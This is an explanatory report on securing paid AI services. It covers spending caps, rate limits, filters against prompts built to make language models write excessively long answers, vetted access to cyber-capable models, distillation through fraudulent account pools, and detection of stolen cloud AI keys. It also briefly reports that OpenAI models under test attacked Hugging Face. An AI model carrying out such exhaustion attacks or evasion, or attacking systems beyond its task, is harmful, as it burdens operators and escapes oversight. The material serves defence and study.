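Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes a similar cap for Google's wider cloud platform. The cap works from estimated costs because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear in billing reports. Requests that have already started still finish, and the customer pays for them. If an administrator lifts the cap by hand without also raising the amount, it stays off for the rest of the month.

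Alerts can be much slower. AWS updates the information in its budgets tool up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, so a company that has set up only a budget alert may get its warning hours late. AWS also offers a spend limit that pauses a customer's resources.

The table shows how much someone could spend during each delay.

| Rate of spending | Ten minutes | Twelve hours |
|---|---|---|
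| One rewritten paper a minute on Opus 5.5, $42 an hour | $7 | $504 |
| Anthropic's Start-tier limits on Opus 5.5 with only new text, $960 an hour | $160 | $11,520 |
| The theft that supplied Jet Night, about $125,000 an hour | About $21,000 | About $1.5 million |

The Jet Night theft lasted less than eight hours, so it could have started and finished between two updates of AWS's budget data. The table also shows that a company needs a rate limit alongside its spending cap, because a delay costs less when the account can only spend slowly.

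Some spending cutoffs also stop services that didn't cause the overspending. Google Cloud customers can have a program disable billing for a project when the project reaches its budget, but Google Cloud's *Disable billing usage with notifications* warns that this shuts down every Google Cloud service in the project. If the retailer ran its online shop in the same project as its chatbot, an expensive conversation with the chatbot could take the shop offline.

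### Fair scheduling

A rate limit can refuse a request even when the server is idle. Fair scheduling avoids this by accepting requests and deciding whose to process next.

The Virtual Token Counter, which Sheng and colleagues published in 2024, keeps a running total of the tokens a server has processed for each customer and next serves the waiting customer with the lowest total. Suppose the analyst sends 50 long reports to the retailer's own server, and then a visitor asks about a parcel. A first-come, first-served system would start all the reports before the question. With the counter, the visitor goes next because the analyst has used far more tokens. If nobody else is waiting, the analyst can use the whole server. Customers can't save up turns by staying away, because a returning customer starts level with the lowest total among those already waiting.

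Li and colleagues tested a scheduler modelled on this design. It pauses a request after 1,024 output tokens, stores its cache and moves it behind the other requests. They ran a 70-billion-weight model on eight data-centre processors and again sent ten attack prompts a minute. The service stayed available with this scheduler but not with the usual first-come, first-served system.

They also tried software that ends an answer when the same four-token sequences recur too often. The service still failed after only a few tens of attack prompts, because the answers repeated ideas without repeating the exact words. Checking every answer also slowed the server from the start.

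The scheduler's main drawback is for people who need long answers. A 10,000-token rewrite would stop and restart nine times, and Li and colleagues found that such requests slowed down considerably. The scheduler was also vulnerable to several attackers at once. If it divides capacity equally among nine customers and one attacker, all with requests waiting, the attacker gets 10%. If the attacker opens 91 accounts, the nine customers share 9%.

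### Filtering out expensive prompts

Another defence is to filter out harmful prompts before they reach the model. Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues (2026), in *SHIELD*, built a filter with three stages. The first compares the prompt's meaning with a database of known attacks, the second searches the prompt for exact text from those attacks, and the third uses a separate language model to assess whether the prompt would cause an excessively long answer. SHIELD rejects a prompt that fails any stage.

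The researchers compared SHIELD with two existing filters on prompts designed to make Llama 2 write too much. One measures perplexity, or how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. The other uses a language model to judge whether the prompt is harmful. The table gives their F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of attacks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

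| Attack | Type of prompt | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS | Fluent requests with many subtasks | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
| GCG-DoS | Meaningless text | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen | Mixed | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL | Meaningless text | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

The perplexity filter detects gibberish well and narrowly beats SHIELD on EOGen, but it does badly on AutoDoS because those prompts read like ordinary requests. SHIELD's advantage is therefore largest against the attacks that a person would also find hardest to spot.

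SHIELD's three stages take 97, 63 and 1,600 milliseconds. It can reject a familiar attack within the first two, but a legitimate question has to pass all three, which takes about 1.8 seconds. That is a long delay to add to a parcel answer that takes four seconds to write. The retailer would also have to pay for the filter's computing.

The researchers don't report how often SHIELD as a whole would block honest customers. They set the first stage so that it raised no false alarms on 100 validation prompts. But even if a filter passes 100 harmless prompts without an error, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, which would mean wrongly blocking 300 out of 10,000 harmless questions.

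For example, SHIELD's software wrote an instruction for the third stage telling the model to treat a request as malicious if it asks for about seven or more responses with detailed explanations. A shopper who wants a detailed comparison of eight laptops might fit that description.

When an attack gets through, SHIELD tests parts of the prompt on a separate copy of the model, finds the part responsible and adds it to the database. This protects against the same text sent from a different account. Sivaroopan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier defence that gives suspected attackers lower priority and shorter answers, which an attacker could escape by changing accounts. However, SHIELD can add a new attack to the database only after it has succeeded once. Because SHIELD screens prompts, it is also unlikely to stop a malicious tool that makes an agent take extra steps.

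### Attacks that stay within the permitted rate

Li and colleagues chose ten requests a minute because they considered it a common limit for commercial services. Anthropic's lowest standard tier now allows 4,000 requests a minute. Ten answers of 32,768 tokens each would total about 328,000 output tokens a minute, which is also within that tier's limit of 400,000 for Opus 5.5.

The attack would cost about $6.55 a minute at Opus 5.5's output price, so an attacker paying for an ordinary Start-tier account would reach the $500 monthly cap after about 76 minutes. A large provider would probably not notice ten extra requests a minute. The retailer's own server is more exposed because visitors pay nothing and no provider's spending cap limits their requests.

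Limits can also slow down someone experimenting to find a weakness, which OWASP considers their main security benefit for AI. OWASP's example of 10,000 queries would take about 167 hours at one query a minute, but an attacker with 100 accounts could finish in an hour and 40 minutes unless the operator also caps total use.

Many attacks need far fewer queries. OWASP estimates that fooling a model the attacker knows nothing about takes thousands, but some attacks that place a small altered patch in an image take only tens. An attacker who prepares on a similar model may need no practice queries on the target. Prompts that cause exhaustion can also be quick to find. Li and colleagues found a successful prompt for four of the eight models they tested within a budget of 10,000 tokens, which took a few minutes. A rate limit would therefore do little to delay the search.

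### When a limit denies service

A limit can shut out the people it is supposed to protect. OWASP allows exceptions for emergency dispatch and medical triage, where refusing a request could put someone in danger. It also allows one for security systems that must inspect all of a network's traffic. If such a system stopped inspecting traffic at a fixed limit, an intruder could send enough harmless traffic to reach that limit and then attack unobserved.

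Providers' limits may also block customers who are still under their caps. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Tier 2 upgrade not propagating to API backend* (2026), a customer reported more than eight days of refused requests after spending about $250 under a new cap of $2,000. Another customer reported in *429 RESOURCE_EXHAUSTED “monthly spending cap exceeded” despite cap set to ¥20,000* (2026) that Gemini had blocked a project at less than half of its cap. These are individual complaints and don't show how common the problem is, but a business that depends on a model should plan for such refusals.

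A monthly cap is particularly disruptive if someone uses it up early. When an account reaches its tier's cap, Anthropic pauses it until the first day of the next month, unless the customer obtains a higher limit. A thief who spent $500 on the first morning of the month could take the retailer's chatbot offline for four weeks.

A daily cap in the retailer's gateway would shorten the interruption. Suppose the chatbot normally answers 1,000 parcel questions a day on Opus 5.5 for $8. A $15 cap leaves room for nearly twice that traffic and keeps the monthly bill below $500. The retailer would still need the provider's cap in case an intruder took over the gateway.

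The gateway could also limit each visitor to 20 questions an hour, one at a time. With the existing length caps, a single visitor could then cost the retailer no more than 36 cents an hour. But someone posing as 42 visitors could use up the day's $15 within an hour, and the chatbot would stop answering until midnight. The retailer could raise the daily cap and risk a larger bill, or keep it low and show customers a simple order-tracking page when the money runs out.

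## Can a powerful model be kept to approved users?

A shopper who gets around the retailer's limits costs it a few dollars. With a model that is very good at breaking into computers, one cheap conversation could do far more harm, and a daily cap wouldn't prevent it. Some developers have therefore begun to reserve certain models for people they have checked. Others let anyone use a model but reserve its most dangerous abilities for those people.

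### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the general approach when models were much weaker. The developer keeps the AI system and lets people use it without giving them copies. The aim is to stop dangerous abilities from spreading while still letting people use the safe ones. The developer has to restrict what users can do with the system and prevent them from removing the restrictions, for example by modifying the software. Shevlane argued that this works best in the cloud, where the developer has more control than over software on a user's own machine.

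Any hosted model with a login is a simple form of structured access. Deciding who should get which abilities is harder. A hospital's security team and a ransomware gang may both ask a model whether attackers could exploit a flaw in the same program. Unless the developer can tell them apart, it must either hinder the hospital or help the gang. Authentication isn't enough because it confirms only identity. Vetting also uses a person's job, employer and record as evidence of intent.

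### From Project Glasswing to one model with two names

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model had found serious flaws in other people's software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of these flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

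Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, so it gave Project Glasswing's members early access and up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and announced about 150 more participants. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) adds that the new participants included power, water and healthcare companies.

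Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 came with safeguards to prevent ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, dates from November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can pay to use Fable, but only applicants Anthropic has vetted can use Mythos. Both cost the same per token. Fable's safeguards seem to have little effect on most users' work. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic gives only the Mythos scores, so the published results don't show how much Fable's safeguards limit an attacker.

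With this arrangement, the service has to decide which model an account may call and which safeguards apply to that account. An attacker who takes over an approved account gets the weaker safeguards too.

### Who qualifies, and for what?

Anthropic and OpenAI began with different policies but have since moved closer together. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's short list of organisations with OpenAI's plan to admit many more people and give them stronger tools as they passed stricter checks. After models it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to a handful of partners, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic opened its programme to individuals and many more organisations in October.

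Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers. OpenAI calls its scheme Daybreak Trusted Access and has two.

| Tier | Who can apply | What the company checks | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Identity, the applicant's security work, login protection | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real |
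| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | All of that, plus evidence of professional testing work and stricter security controls | Authorised attacks on systems to find weaknesses, for up to 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | All of that, plus authority to test critical systems, in a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, for up to 25 users |
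| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Identity, intended use, risk, ability to strengthen security | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | The same factors | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

OpenAI requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its most specialised model. Anthropic has moved the original Glasswing members into its top tier.

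Anthropic asks Red Team Access applicants for the kind of evidence a careful customer would want from a security contractor. An established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or public credit for a flaw it found. A smaller firm without these must have been in business for at least a year and have two testers with recognised certificates. It also needs recent proof of work, such as a test report with the client's details removed.

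If the retailer wanted its two security employees to analyse malware, it would apply for Defense Access. Anthropic aims to answer applications within two days. The retailer couldn't use its gateway's long-lived key, because Anthropic requires approved users to replace API keys every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys even in the lowest tier. The retailer also couldn't offer its approved access to shoppers through its chatbot, because Anthropic requires separate approval for any service to customers. OpenAI bans reselling or passing on Daybreak access.

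Software enforces some of these rules. Anthropic's service keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply, and cuts off all of an organisation's workspaces if the organisation exceeds its user limit. OpenAI accepts GPT-6 Cyber requests only from network addresses on an approved list. But Anthropic relies on the applicant's own statement for other rules, such as those on background checks and company-owned devices, and that statement can be wrong or out of date.

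Anthropic says it can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. To detect violations, it normally stores approved users' requests and the model's answers, for 30 days with Mythos. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page when it would withdraw an approval. An administrator at the customer can switch Daybreak off for a person or project. Access to an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, ends for everyone when OpenAI removes it from the API in February 2027. Neither company gives an expiry date for approvals on its help page, so customers have to remember to remove people who change jobs.

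### Identity papers, payment cards and national borders

Most customers never apply to these programmes, so developers also check ordinary accounts. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check that usually takes under five minutes. The user presents a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and student cards aren't accepted. Anthropic asks for the check when someone wants to use certain capabilities, during routine checks, or for other safety or legal reasons.

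Anthropic also asks organisations for their legal name, address and registration number. If an organisation uses a cloud provider, an administrator has to run a command that proves control of the cloud account. This makes it harder for a stranger to apply in the name of a real hospital.

Payment details help connect accounts that look separate, since accounts with different names but the same card may belong to one customer. An account's network address gives a rough location, which matters because Anthropic doesn't sell access in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere.

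Each of these signals can mislead. An honest employee may travel, and a dishonest customer can use somebody else's card or connect through a home internet connection in another country. The document and selfie are harder to fake in large numbers, but they only confirm that a real person opened the account, and that person may be working for someone else.

### The accounts that copied Claude

Companies that wanted to copy Anthropic's models have severely tested the regional ban. They used distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Developers legitimately distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones, but a competitor can also distill them secretly.

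Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They reached Claude through resellers, called transfer stations, that replaced any account Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used to copy Claude with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

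Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, which fraudsters had used most. Programmes that give trusted people easier access evidently attract people who want to pass as trusted.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes further copying campaigns to seven Chinese developers and gives totals for five of them.

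| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the daily peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day period |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day period |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |

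At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Each account averaged about 850, or one every 100 seconds, while Anthropic's lowest standard tier allows 4,000 requests a minute on Opus 5.5. A limit on each account would not have exposed the campaign. Anthropic had to recognise that thousands of accounts were being used for the same kinds of work. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

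The other two developers got Claude's answers less directly. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such records. Banning accounts can't recover answers that a reseller has already sold.

The five totals add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly 12 times the February figure. Copying may not have grown 12-fold, because the reports cover different companies and periods, and Anthropic may have become better at detecting it. But the tighter checks probably didn't stop well-funded companies. Even at $20 each, 5,000 verified identities would cost $100,000, which a large AI company could easily afford.

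These attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and favours stricter export controls on China. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The method is more certain than the exact counts, since Google and Unit 42 have independently described the same trade in pooled accounts.

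### Does a smaller list leak less?

Transfer stations mostly sell models that anyone can buy in a permitted country. Anthropic says it has seen no attempt to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which were never on general sale. This suggests a short list of approved customers is harder to get around than a regional ban, though Anthropic can report only the attempts it detects.

Outsiders can gain access even when the list of approved users is short, as happened when some reached Mythos Preview through a contractor. The later tiers address this by requiring outside testing firms to apply in their own names and by admitting only the team members named in a Red Team or Specialized application. A security firm that uses Mythos to serve customers must normally have its own staff operate the model and give customers only the finished report. Customers never send inputs to the model, so the firm doesn't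 become another access point.

The stricter tiers also require employees to use accounts on the company's domain and a login method that resists phishing, in which a fake page tricks someone into revealing a password or code. These measures make it harder to lend or steal an account, but they don't stop an approved employee from asking questions for a friend.

### Open-weight models catch up within months

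Vetting users controls access only to models that a developer keeps on its own or its partners' servers. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Nobody can check who runs such a model at home, and its safeguards are easy to bypass, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* points out.

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depend on the test. *Open-weight models*, a research collection from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, puts the best one, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity as of October 2026. Epoch AI reported in May that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones in general abilities by an average of four months since January. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a gap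 of four to seven months in cybersecurity in July, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

If Epoch AI's gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could have downloaded a model of similar ability by early November 2026. This date is a rough guide, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks when it came out, but still well below the strongest closed American models. Other closed models matter too, as AISI recorded a similarly large jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month as Mythos Preview.

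The best reply to this objection is that even a short delay is valuable. Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* quotes Anthropic's forecast that many other companies would have models of this class "within 6 to 12 months", possibly without safeguards. Flaws that maintainers fix in that time will be gone when attackers get such models. Developers also have to restrict each new generation of models, so defenders get a series of short head starts.

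The value of a head start depends on how quickly repairs reach people's computers. Glasswing's partners had found 10,000 flaws by June, but that figure doesn't measure how many were repaired. In another study in its collection, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published in its code but not yet sent to users. The model used the fixes to locate the weaknesses and build working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. A company that takes a month to install updates could lose much of the benefit of a six-month lead.

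Open-weight models also help defenders, including defenders no developer has approved. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models attacked it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. A critic in the same article replies that hospitals can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can. Both points seem right, and the second is a reason to give hospitals the strong models early.

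### Who pays for the precaution?

Vetting requires honest users to give up some privacy. Persona, the company that runs Anthropic's identity checks, holds their documents and selfies. Anthropic can view these, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or train models on them. This limits where the images could leak from, but a researcher who works under a pseudonym still has to reveal a legal name to two companies.

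The records of approved users' requests may be more sensitive than their passports, because a security team's conversations can contain details of flaws that nobody has repaired. Anthropic normally requires the ability to review these conversations. It is developing a system that would run the safety checks on records in the customer's own storage, but until that system is ready, only some customers are exempt from this requirement.

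Restriction also excludes people who would use the model well. An independent researcher can apply for Anthropic's lowest tier but not for permission to develop attacks, however good their record. Smaller organisations similarly objected to being left out of information about the flaws Glasswing found. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its rules on sharing these findings after complaints from lawmakers and others, including Representative Josh Gottheimer, who argued that no contract should prevent an organisation from warning others about an urgent risk.

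Some countries have less access than others. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access, according to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, so it may refuse a capable company because of that company's government. The US government also helps to review every new application for the top tier. In June it issued an export-control directive suspending access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5* reports. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations with the government's approval. A foreign hospital that depends on such a model could lose it through a decision its own country had no say in.

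Much of the benefit reaches people without access. When a maintainer repairs OpenBSD, everyone in any country who installs the update is safer. This doesn't help with software that only one country uses, such as a tax ministry's own system, because no participant elsewhere has a reason to examine it. Anthropic has tried to narrow this gap by adding organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes building the model into security products, so that a small hospital can benefit without passing the checks itself.

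### Is there evidence that vetting reduces misuse?

Anthropic's September report comes closest to answering this question. It covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. But far fewer people could use Mythos than Anthropic's other models, so misuse would have been rare even without vetting. For example, if one user in 10,000 misuses a model and 5,000 people get access without vetting, there is a 61% chance that none of them misuses it.

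Any paying customer can use Fable, so vetting can't explain its clean record, but its safeguards may. According to the same report, Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity abilities and gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. It then switched to Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. A study that counted misuse only on Fable would have recorded this as a success, even though Zhipu carried on with other models.

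Better evidence would come from comparing confirmed misuse per million requests between vetted and unvetted users who have the same model and safeguards. Developers are unlikely to give dangerous abilities to randomly chosen unvetted users, but they could run this comparison with milder abilities, or compare misuse before and after a tier's rules change. They would also have to follow refused applicants, as far as possible, to see how many get the same help from another model.

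In a more practical test, outside investigators would apply, with the developer's permission, using false companies, borrowed identities and expired certificates, and publish how many applications were approved. The developer could separately report how many honest applicants it refused and how long the rest waited. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published such figures, so the case for vetting still depends mainly on the value of delay.

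## How is misuse noticed, who must act, and who pays?

A developer has to notice that a vetted customer has broken the rules before it can withdraw access. The retailer likewise has to notice when its own keys are misused. When a thief uses one, the provider sees a genuine key and an account that is allowed to call the model. FortiGuard Labs, the research team of the security company Fortinet, describes such a request to Amazon Bedrock as "indistinguishable from legitimate use" at the level of the API.

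Anyone looking for a thief has to examine the circumstances of a request, such as where it came from, which model it used and what the same identity did just before.

### A new identity that bought a model

FortiGuard published a typical case in September 2026. Someone obtained a long-lived key with administrator rights to a company's AWS account. The intruder used it to create a new identity, subscribed that identity to at least one model through Amazon's online marketplace, and began running the model at the company's expense.

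An administrator is allowed to do each of these things but seldom does them all in quick succession. Mimura (2026), in a Japanese summary of the case, notes that FortiGuard did not disclose the victim, the size of the bill or how the key leaked, so the case offers evidence of how such a theft unfolds but not of its cost.

FortiGuard advises companies to act when the first use of an AI service coincides with a second signal, such as a new identity, an unfamiliar network address or a series of refused requests, and not to treat first use alone as proof of theft. The retailer should therefore investigate if an identity created four minutes ago uses Bedrock from another country, but it doesn't need to if a developer tries Bedrock for the first time from the office.

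| Signal | Why it is suspicious | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar model | The retailer's chatbot uses only Haiku 5.5 | A developer is comparing models |
| Unfamiliar region or network | The gateway always calls from the same place | The retailer has moved its gateway |
| Sudden volume | Resellers send many customers' requests through one key | A sale has begun |
| Brief test calls | A thief is checking whether a key works | An engineer is checking a new connection |
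| Disabled logging | An intruder wants to hide | Someone is trying to save on storage |

Many companies use only one or two cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one part of the world, so they may not look at activity in the others. AWS's guide for investigators describes a case with alerts for failed attempts to manage identities in one region, sign-ins without multifactor authentication, and unusual Bedrock requests from a second region. An employee who saw only one of these alerts might dismiss it.

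### The thief's test request

Thieves often test a key before they use or sell it. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) examines two programs that check lists of stolen AWS credentials to see which can run models on Bedrock. McCloskey, who works at the monitoring company Datadog, found both programs on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for analysis.

The program leaves a recognisable sequence in the victim's log. It uses one credential to look up the associated account, list the available models in several regions, and then send a model a one-word message with the reply capped at four tokens. Even on Opus 5.5, such a message would cost about a hundredth of a cent, so a spending alert would not detect it. The retailer's gateway does not need to make these requests, because its developers have already configured which model it uses and where.

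Bedrock has more than one function for sending a request to a model. These two programs use one, while other criminal tools Datadog has studied use another. McCloskey advises defenders to monitor both.

The security company Elastic has turned part of this sequence into an automatic rule. *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* raises an alert when a long-lived key lists the models and then calls one within 15 minutes. Elastic considers this unusual because most legitimate programs on Bedrock use short-lived credentials. A developer testing the service with a long-lived key would also set off the alert. If the retailer moved all its programs to short-lived credentials, it would get fewer false alarms from this rule and could take each alert more seriously.

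Defenders can also detect credential theft by planting fake credentials that only raise an alarm when someone uses them. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes placing such credentials on decoy machines. Over six days, one operator working from six rented machines stole 53 of them. In the first theft, the operator took 17 sets of credentials and tried them on Bedrock's cheapest model within ten seconds.

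Decoys produce few false alarms because no legitimate program has a reason to use them. But they work only if the thief takes one, and a thief who finds a real key in a phone app may never come across a decoy. The ten-second figure comes from a single operator, but it shows that a company can't count on even a few minutes between a leak and the first attempt to use the leaked key.

### How much activity is too much?

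Elastic's rule *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* flags any identity that makes at least 500 calls to one model. In the theft that supplied Jet Night, the calls averaged more than 17 a second, so the thief would have reached 500 in about half a minute and run up roughly $1,000 in charges. The retailer's chatbot, which answers 1,000 questions a day, would also reach 500, but it would take half a day. The retailer should therefore base its threshold on its own normal traffic and count calls over a fixed period, such as 500 calls in ten minutes.

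Some thefts are much faster. Business Standard (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company CrowdStrike saw nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. At an assumed one cent per request, that would cost nearly $2,000 before a rule that runs every five minutes could detect it. Only a rate limit, which acts on each request, could have stopped such a burst early.

Speed can also suggest that software is carrying out an intrusion. Elastic Security Labs' *56 AWS API calls in 141 milliseconds* reconstructs an intrusion run by an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI. The 56 calls came at a rate of about 400 a second, faster than a person could make them by hand. But ordinary scripts can also work that fast, so the retailer would need to know whether it had one that did. The intrusion lasted 16 days and involved eight identities in four accounts, so an employee watching one identity in one account would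 have seen only part of it.

The best detection rules differ between accounts. According to IAMTrail's *GuardDuty Announcements*, Amazon's threat-detection service began letting customers choose extra rules for each account in September 2026, because an action that is routine in one account may be a sign of a break-in in another. Customers can first run a rule silently to see how many alerts it would produce. The retailer could use strict rules in the account for its warehouse records, where nobody uses AI, and looser ones in its test account.

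Disabled logging is one of the stronger signs of misuse, because honest employees seldom have a reason to turn it off. Splunk's *Analytics Story*, a set of detection rules for Bedrock, checks for this and for the deletion of guardrails, which are filters that block harmful answers. The retailer can detect the change only if it separately records who changes its settings, which it can do on AWS with a service called CloudTrail.

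Bedrock records the content of requests only if the customer turns on logging. Turning it on might deter thieves who check the setting first, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Securing AI Workloads in AWS* describes. Other thieves will turn it off, but that should raise an alert.

### How the loss grows with time

If a thief spends money at a steady rate, the loss is:

spending per hour × (hours until someone notices + hours until the use stops)

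The table assumes that use stops as soon as someone notices and that the account has no spending cap. Its lower rate is $42 an hour, the cost of having Opus 5.5 rewrite a research paper every minute. Its higher rate is $100,000 a day, which some of the victims in Google's investigation exceeded, according to Sugue.

| How the retailer notices | Delay | Loss at $42 an hour | Loss at $100,000 a day |
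|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic rule | 5 minutes | $3.50 | About $350 |
| Employee reading alerts | 1 hour | $42 | About $4,200 |
| Delayed budget alert | 12 hours | $504 | $50,000 |
| Staff returning after a weekend | 63 hours | $2,646 | $262,500 |
| Monthly bill | 30 days | $30,240 | $3 million |

The last figure is unlikely in practice, because a small customer would reach its provider's limits long before then. The table is more useful for comparing ways of noticing a theft.

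A fast alarm is of little use if nobody can act on it quickly. Suppose an automatic rule detects the more expensive theft after five minutes, but the only employee who can cancel the key is asleep and takes two hours to respond. The retailer loses about $8,700, 96% of it after the alarm. Letting a second employee cancel keys might save more than buying a better detection system.

The retailer could also let software cancel a key automatically, but a false alarm would then take the chatbot offline. The retailer could reserve automatic cancellation for events that should never happen, such as a request for Fable 5.2 made with the chatbot's key. For a less certain sign of misuse, such as a doubling of traffic, the software could slow the requests and call an employee.

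### What to do after a theft

The retailer should first revoke the stolen credential, because the thief can keep spending money until then. It should also preserve its logs. Many systems delete old entries automatically, so OWASP recommends suspending deletion as soon as an investigation begins.

**Ending sessions.** A thief may have used the key to sign in or to get short-lived access tokens, some of which can keep working after the retailer revokes the key. The retailer also has to end those sessions or block every access token issued before a certain time. This will briefly interrupt legitimate programs that use the same identity, but they can request new tokens.

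In FortiGuard's case, cancelling the leaked key would not have stopped the theft, because the intruder had already created another identity and was using it to run the model. The retailer should list every identity, key and role created or changed since the leak, in all of its accounts and regions.

When a customer creates a long-lived key for Bedrock, AWS also creates an easily missed user account for it, with permission to view some other parts of the cloud account. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock API Key Phantom User Activity Outside Bedrock* explains that an intruder can create ordinary AWS keys for this "phantom user" and use them outside Bedrock. If the customer deletes only the Bedrock key, those keys could still work.

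**Restoring logs and limits.** Unit 42 reports that thieves use privileged accounts to disable logs and alerts, remove billing limits, create keys and enable models. The retailer should reverse all of these changes. If it has enough staff, one person should restore the logs while another looks for new keys, because until the logs are back on, an intruder who is still in the account could create another key without leaving a record.

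If the thief got the key through a flaw in the retailer's website, the same flaw will expose the replacement key. The retailer therefore has to trace how the thief got in by finding out when the misuse began, which identity made the first suspicious request, and where that identity's credential was stored. If it can't find an answer, it should replace every credential stored in the same place.

Many companies don't complete even the first step. For *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*, Truffle Security tested 10,616 leaked AWS keys in August 2026 and found that 88% still worked. Of these, 768 gave full control of a company's account. The typical working key was five years old, and its owner had never replaced it. Truffle Security tested only keys that had worked when it first found them in public, so the 88% excludes keys that owners cancelled before then.

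AWS restricts keys when it detects that they have leaked, but The Next Web's *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work* reports that the restrictions still permit many damaging actions. The retailer should start its own response when AWS warns it, and not assume that AWS has contained the problem.

### What should a company record?

OWASP recommends logging requests and agents' actions as far as the law permits, including whether a person approved each action. The log should also include changes to the model, its standing instructions and its safeguards, because a change may explain strange behaviour or be a sign of an intrusion.

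OWASP wants companies to decide in advance what counts as an incident and how to respond to each kind. An alert should include enough detail for the person who receives it, and perhaps suggest a next step. If software detects an attack with high confidence, it can stop the request. If the detection is less certain, the software can limit the account while somebody investigates. For minor events, a log entry may be enough.

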